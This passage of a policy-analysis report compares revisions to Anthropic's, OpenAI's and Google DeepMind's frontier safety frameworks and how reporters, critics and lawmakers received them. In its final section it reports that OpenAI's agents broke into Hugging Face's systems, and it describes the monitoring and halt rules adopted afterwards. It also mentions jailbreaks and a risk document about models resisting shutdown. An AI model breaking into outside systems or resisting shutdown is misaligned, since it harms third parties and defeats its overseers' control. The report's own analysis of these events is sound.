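| Compliance framework, under SB 53 | Only if it promises protection from these employees | The public, within 30 days and with a justification, if the change is material | The attorney general could act if Anthropic failed to publish or justify the change, but not merely because the new standard was lower |
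| Safety framework, under the EU code | Only if it promises protection from these employees | The AI Office, within five business days | The AI Office could question whether the remaining protection was adequate |

The change in the first row required a new version of the policy in 2025, but it wouldn't under version 3.4, which no longer says which employees the security must stop. Anthropic promises only to keep its protections at least as robust as before, so it could decide, without editing the policy, that it was no longer trying to stop its own engineers. If it actually weakened a control, such as the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, it would have to amend the policy or break it. Any noteworthy change in its safeguards would also have to appear in a later Risk Report.

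SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The compliance framework therefore has to address insiders, but the law does not set a minimum level of protection. If Anthropic described its measures in general terms, it could narrow them considerably without making the text inaccurate.

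The 30-day period would do little to address Ryan Greenblatt's complaint that Anthropic had lowered the standard just before releasing a model. If Anthropic changed its framework eight days before releasing a new model, as it did with Claude Opus 4, it would still have 22 days after the release to publish its justification. Before the release, it would have to publish a report on the steps it had taken to follow its framework, but that report would cover the new, weaker version. The reasons Anthropic gave in its 2025 changelog would probably have satisfied the law.

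SB 53 would be more useful if Anthropic had misrepresented its security. Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka claimed that the company was falling short of its security standard, but outsiders could not check this. Under the current law, a materially false statement about security could lead to a penalty, and an employee who reported a violation would be legally protected from retaliation.

If an engineer copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, Anthropic might not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report unauthorized tampering with a model, normally within 15 days, if it causes serious harm.

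## How were similar revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers received?

Reporters covered OpenAI's April 2025 policy revision the day it came out, although OpenAI did not have Anthropic's reputation for caution. Most of the criticism concerned changes that OpenAI had announced itself. Google DeepMind's later revisions mainly added protections. British lawmakers complained publicly about Google DeepMind over a late safety report, not a policy change.

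| Revision | Direction | How the company announced it | First known report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | Mixed | Blog post and an interview | Same day |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Mostly tighter | Blog post | Same day |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Mostly tighter | Note added to the September post | A specialist newsletter, date unclear |
| OpenAI's planned rewrite, August 18, 2026 | Tighter safeguards, with the new text still to come | Blog post and press briefing | Same day |

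It is unclear whether any official responded to these revisions themselves.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, for the first time since introducing it in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development. Until it has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development."

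The table compares the two versions. The old wording on audits and fine-tuning comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post by a critic of the company. The last column refers to OpenAI's blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Did OpenAI announce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release limit | No model above "medium" risk | High-level models allowed with adequate safeguards | Only the new rule |
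| Careless rivals | No comparable section | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on four conditions | Yes |
| Persuasion | A tracked risk | Left to usage rules and investigations of misuse | Yes |
| Outside audits | Independent third parties "will" audit test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | No |
| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning where appropriate, for example if OpenAI will release the weights | No |

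OpenAI's change to its release limit was smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. But OpenAI had planned to measure that risk again after adding safeguards, so the old rule did not ban every model with dangerous abilities. OpenAI abandoned this method as "flawed" in the new version. The forum post also described the method as inadequate, because a safeguarded model may refuse a plain question and still answer it when jailbroken.

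OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under its framework caused more disagreement. It had tracked whether its models could change people's views, and its recent models had reached the medium level. OpenAI then limited the framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said persuasion did not meet its criteria. Instead, it would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

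Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. The forum post also accepted the change, with some worry about models that deceive people.

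The two changes OpenAI did not announce received less attention. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out on X that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments." Fortune quoted him the next day and noted that he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Neither Fortune nor Axios mentioned the weaker promise on audits. OpenAI's change log, which lists only "key changes," also omits it.

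According to the forum post, OpenAI had never kept either promise. Its author called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest." GovAI later defended Anthropic's version 3.0 on similar grounds. But when a company removes a promise it hasn't kept, it also removes the text critics could have cited to show this.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025

OpenAI published its revision 15 days after Anthropic's version 2.1 and 29 days before version 2.2, so all three appeared under similar political and commercial conditions.

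| | Anthropic 2.1 | OpenAI | Anthropic 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loosening | No promise to define ASL-4 tests early | Option to respond to careless rivals, and persuasion no longer tracked | Fewer insiders covered by the security standard |
| Company's description | "Minor updates" | A "sharper focus" on the most important risks | "A minor revision" |
| Did the web announcement state the loosening? | No | Yes, for these two changes | Yes |
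| Earliest known report or criticism of it | 52 days later | Same day | 9 days later |

OpenAI's changes drew scrutiny faster than Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI publicized them more. It published a blog post, and its safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal gave Axios an interview. Anthropic posted its changes on a page of policy updates.

Publishing a change was not enough by itself to draw attention, since Anthropic had also openly stated its change in version 2.2. That change concerned a rule about insiders, which makes a less obvious news story than OpenAI's decision to stop testing whether its models can manipulate voters.

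A serious weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI had rewritten its whole policy for the first time in 16 months, while Anthropic had made narrow edits to a policy it had rewritten the previous autumn. A reporter could reasonably have thought OpenAI's revision more important without knowing how either company had presented its changes. OpenAI had also released its GPT-4.1 model that week without a safety report, which gave critics another reason to examine its promises.

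Comparing the changes within OpenAI's revision is more informative, because the company, date and document size are the same. OpenAI announced some of the changes that loosened its policy, and those made headlines. It left two others out of the announcement. One reached Fortune through a former employee, and the other appeared in a specialist's line-by-line comparison. Anthropic's less visible changes also became known through people who already followed the company closely. However, this is only one document, and the unannounced changes were also more technical.

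### The clause on careless rivals

On the day of the revision, TechCrunch ran the headline *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Fortune quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's announcement, then quoted two critics. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said "the race to the bottom is speeding up," and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone."

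Fortune did not report the next sentence of the announcement, which contained the conditions. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if it:

- rigorously confirmed that a rival had developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards
- judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledged the change
- kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shared information to support that claim

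The Decoder, a technology news site, did mention the condition about overall risk.

These conditions may be less demanding in practice than they appear. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The second condition would then be the main limit, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met it. That condition also becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous, because anyone OpenAI's model might help could already use the rival's.

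The clause could also weaken safeguards across the industry if other companies adopted it. If one company had very weak safeguards, three others could each lower theirs to slightly above that level and still meet the fourth condition, leaving the whole industry close to its least careful member. OpenAI included this condition "to avoid a race to the bottom," but it only requires each company's safeguards to be stronger than the weakest company's.

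The forum post's author nevertheless approved of the clause. The author did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought a promise to announce the change and provide evidence was better than none. The clause might also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, in the footnote it added in version 2.0. The next table compares both clauses with version 3.0.

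| | Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | Existing safeguards, with stronger ones recommended to the industry |
| When the company may do less | A rival has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or soon will | OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | No special finding needed, unless a promise to delay applies |
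| Lower limit | None stated | Above the rival's level | Existing ASL-3 protections |
| Public explanation | Acknowledge the overall danger and press for regulation | Acknowledge the change and support the claim of better safeguards | Compare safeguards in a Risk Report if rivals' conduct helped justify the decision |
| Where the company disclosed it | Footnote, omitted from the changelog | Announcement and change log | Announcement and appendix |

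OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in most respects, yet it made a headline within hours. None of the five articles about version 3.0 compared earlier in this report mentioned Anthropic's footnote, which the company had added 16 months before. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI disclosed its clause in a paragraph of a blog post.

Version 3.0 went further than OpenAI's clause, and it drew wider coverage and harsher headlines. OpenAI kept its rule but reserved the right to relax it, while Anthropic withdrew its general rule. The wider coverage therefore does not show that reporters held Anthropic to a higher standard. The Kaplan interview and the Pentagon dispute may also have added to the coverage, and AI had become a bigger story in the ten months between the two revisions.

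The April 2025 coverage shows that a competitor clause can draw critical attention even when the company lacks Anthropic's reputation. Reputation may still have added to the coverage in February 2026. Isolating its effect would require a comparison with a company that had a different reputation and dropped an equally important promise at about the same time. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have dropped such a promise.

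### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of the company's policy, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The policy sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional protections.

Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defined harmful manipulation as the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company also began to require a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such reviews had previously covered external releases.

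The company also wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warranted the strictest treatment. This could have loosened the policy if some less extreme dangers no longer met the definitions. The announcement did not show the old and new wording side by side, so readers had to compare the documents to see whether this had happened.

Axios reported Google DeepMind's revision the same day in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). When Axios asked what the company was doing about manipulation, a representative said new tests included studies with human participants. SiliconANGLE (2025), a trade publication, also covered the revision that day and quoted the company's account at length. The Axios headline was about a danger the company had added, which was easier to explain than a possible change in its definitions.

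Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" harm that falls short of severe, which may have closed part of any gap left by the sharper definitions. The company also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard includes dedicated insider-threat teams, background checks for employees with sensitive access, and staff ready to respond to incidents at any hour. Anthropic had narrowed its own insider protections in May 2025.

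Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework was the only version that came without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article by a GovAI staff member. The company instead added a short section to its September announcement. The changes mostly reflected well on Google DeepMind, so a quiet release is weak evidence that a company has something to hide.

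The newsletter's author considered version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, but criticized its governance section as thin. Google DeepMind did not say who could block a release or what would happen if internal teams disagreed. It also said it might involve outsiders "as needed," without explaining when.

### The letter from British lawmakers

Google DeepMind drew official criticism in August 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google published a six-page model card about a week later and a longer report in late June.

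On August 29, about five months after the release, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public." The letter relied on commitments that Google had signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included public transparency about testing and about any role that governments played in it. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to:

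- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company labels it experimental
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
- name the government agencies and other outside groups that test each model, and say when they do so

TIME, which received the letter before publication, counted 60 parliamentarians who had signed it. PauseAI UK now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They signed as individuals, so the letter was not an inquiry by a parliamentary committee or regulator.

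A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company was meeting its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). This answered part of the third request, since the signatories had complained that Google would not confirm whether the institute had taken part. The spokesperson did not explain why the first safety information came out three weeks after the model.

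This was easier for lawmakers to take up than a change in a company's policy. Google had made the promise at a summit that the British government co-hosted, and anyone could see that the report was missing. PauseAI UK, which campaigns against the rapid development of AI, also had volunteers email their representatives and ask them to sign. A lawmaker who wanted to object to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have had to find a footnote in a document that Anthropic was entitled to rewrite.

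Other companies had similar lapses. Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. These cases concerned what companies disclosed about their models, not changes to their safety policies.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and involve outside organizations.

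It had already paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required automated monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as the earlier model Sol. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning behavior. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not rule out a serious security violation within another 30 minutes.

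Reporters covered the announcement that day, after a briefing with OpenAI's leaders. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the company's description of a broader tightening of standards. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) led with the pause. Both accurately described the measures OpenAI had taken, but nobody outside the company could yet tell whether the new policy would be stricter, because OpenAI had not published it.

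Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* both said that most of the framework dated from 2023. They overlooked OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite, which redefined the danger levels and added the clause on careless rivals, even though Axios had covered it. Coverage of Anthropic's version 3.0 had a similar gap.

The Next Web also wrote that the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to was the 20 percent of computing power it used for monitoring. OpenAI had given that figure as an estimate, and it was relative to the computing power used to run the monitored models, not the company's total. The requirement to monitor certain models was firmer than the estimate of how much computing power monitoring would take.

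Neither article mentioned the rule to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model." On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra had reached the level and still linked to the April 2025 framework.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when it considered the Critical safeguards specified. Some Astra training continued in August under the strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other projects stayed paused. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the model's level and was already defining the safeguards. A critic could answer that OpenAI was writing the standard for a model it had already built. That criticism resembles Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's version 2.2, although OpenAI was adding protections and Anthropic had narrowed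 its standard.

The articles also differed on the team behind the framework. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. But its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on a Financial Times report, has an August 18 update in which OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

The House members wrote to OpenAI about rogue agents before the company announced the rewrite. By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage of a model's development, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It is unclear whether the company had published a new version of the framework by then.

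### Did other companies follow version 3.0?

GovAI worried in March 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. So far, the two announcements that followed from Anthropic's largest rivals don't support that worry. Google DeepMind mostly tightened its policy in April, and OpenAI justified its August plans by citing its models' abilities and the Hugging Face break-in. Neither company cited version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in its announcement. A smaller company might have cited it, and a company can follow Anthropic's example without saying so.

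Companies borrow from one another's safety policies. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that it had drawn on Meta's policy for its criteria for choosing which risks to track. It did not credit Anthropic for the clause on careless rivals, though Anthropic had published a similar one first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate compliance frameworks for legal purposes, which Google DeepMind had not done when it released version 3.1 of its framework.

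### Did specialists judge the companies alike?

The specialists who compared these texts complained of weak outside checks at all three companies. GovAI wrote that Anthropic would be grading its own homework. The forum post's author objected that OpenAI would seek outside testing only when it saw fit, and the newsletter's author found little outside accountability at Google DeepMind. They also credited each company with particular improvements. Two of the three analyses came from people at GovAI, so their agreement is less independent than it seems.

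Systematic trackers are less useful for judging revisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which standard elements each company's policy contains. In an edition covering 12 companies, all 12 policies described how the company would update them, nine addressed how often to test models, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not set such conditions.

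This method shows whether an element is present, but not how strong it is. Anthropic could drop its general promise to pause and still count as having conditions for halting, because version 3.0 kept two narrow promises to delay. OpenAI could likewise make its promised outside audits optional and still be listed among the companies that mention accountability.

Graders try to measure how strong a company's policy is, but they usually score it against a common list of criteria, not the company's earlier promises. A company can therefore loosen its policy and still rank first, as Anthropic did in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, two months after narrowing its insider protections. The lower grade SaferAI gave Anthropic in October 2024 is more relevant because it followed a specific revision. There is no known equivalent for OpenAI's April 2025 framework, so readers cannot tell from the grades whether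 specialists penalized the two companies equally for similar changes.
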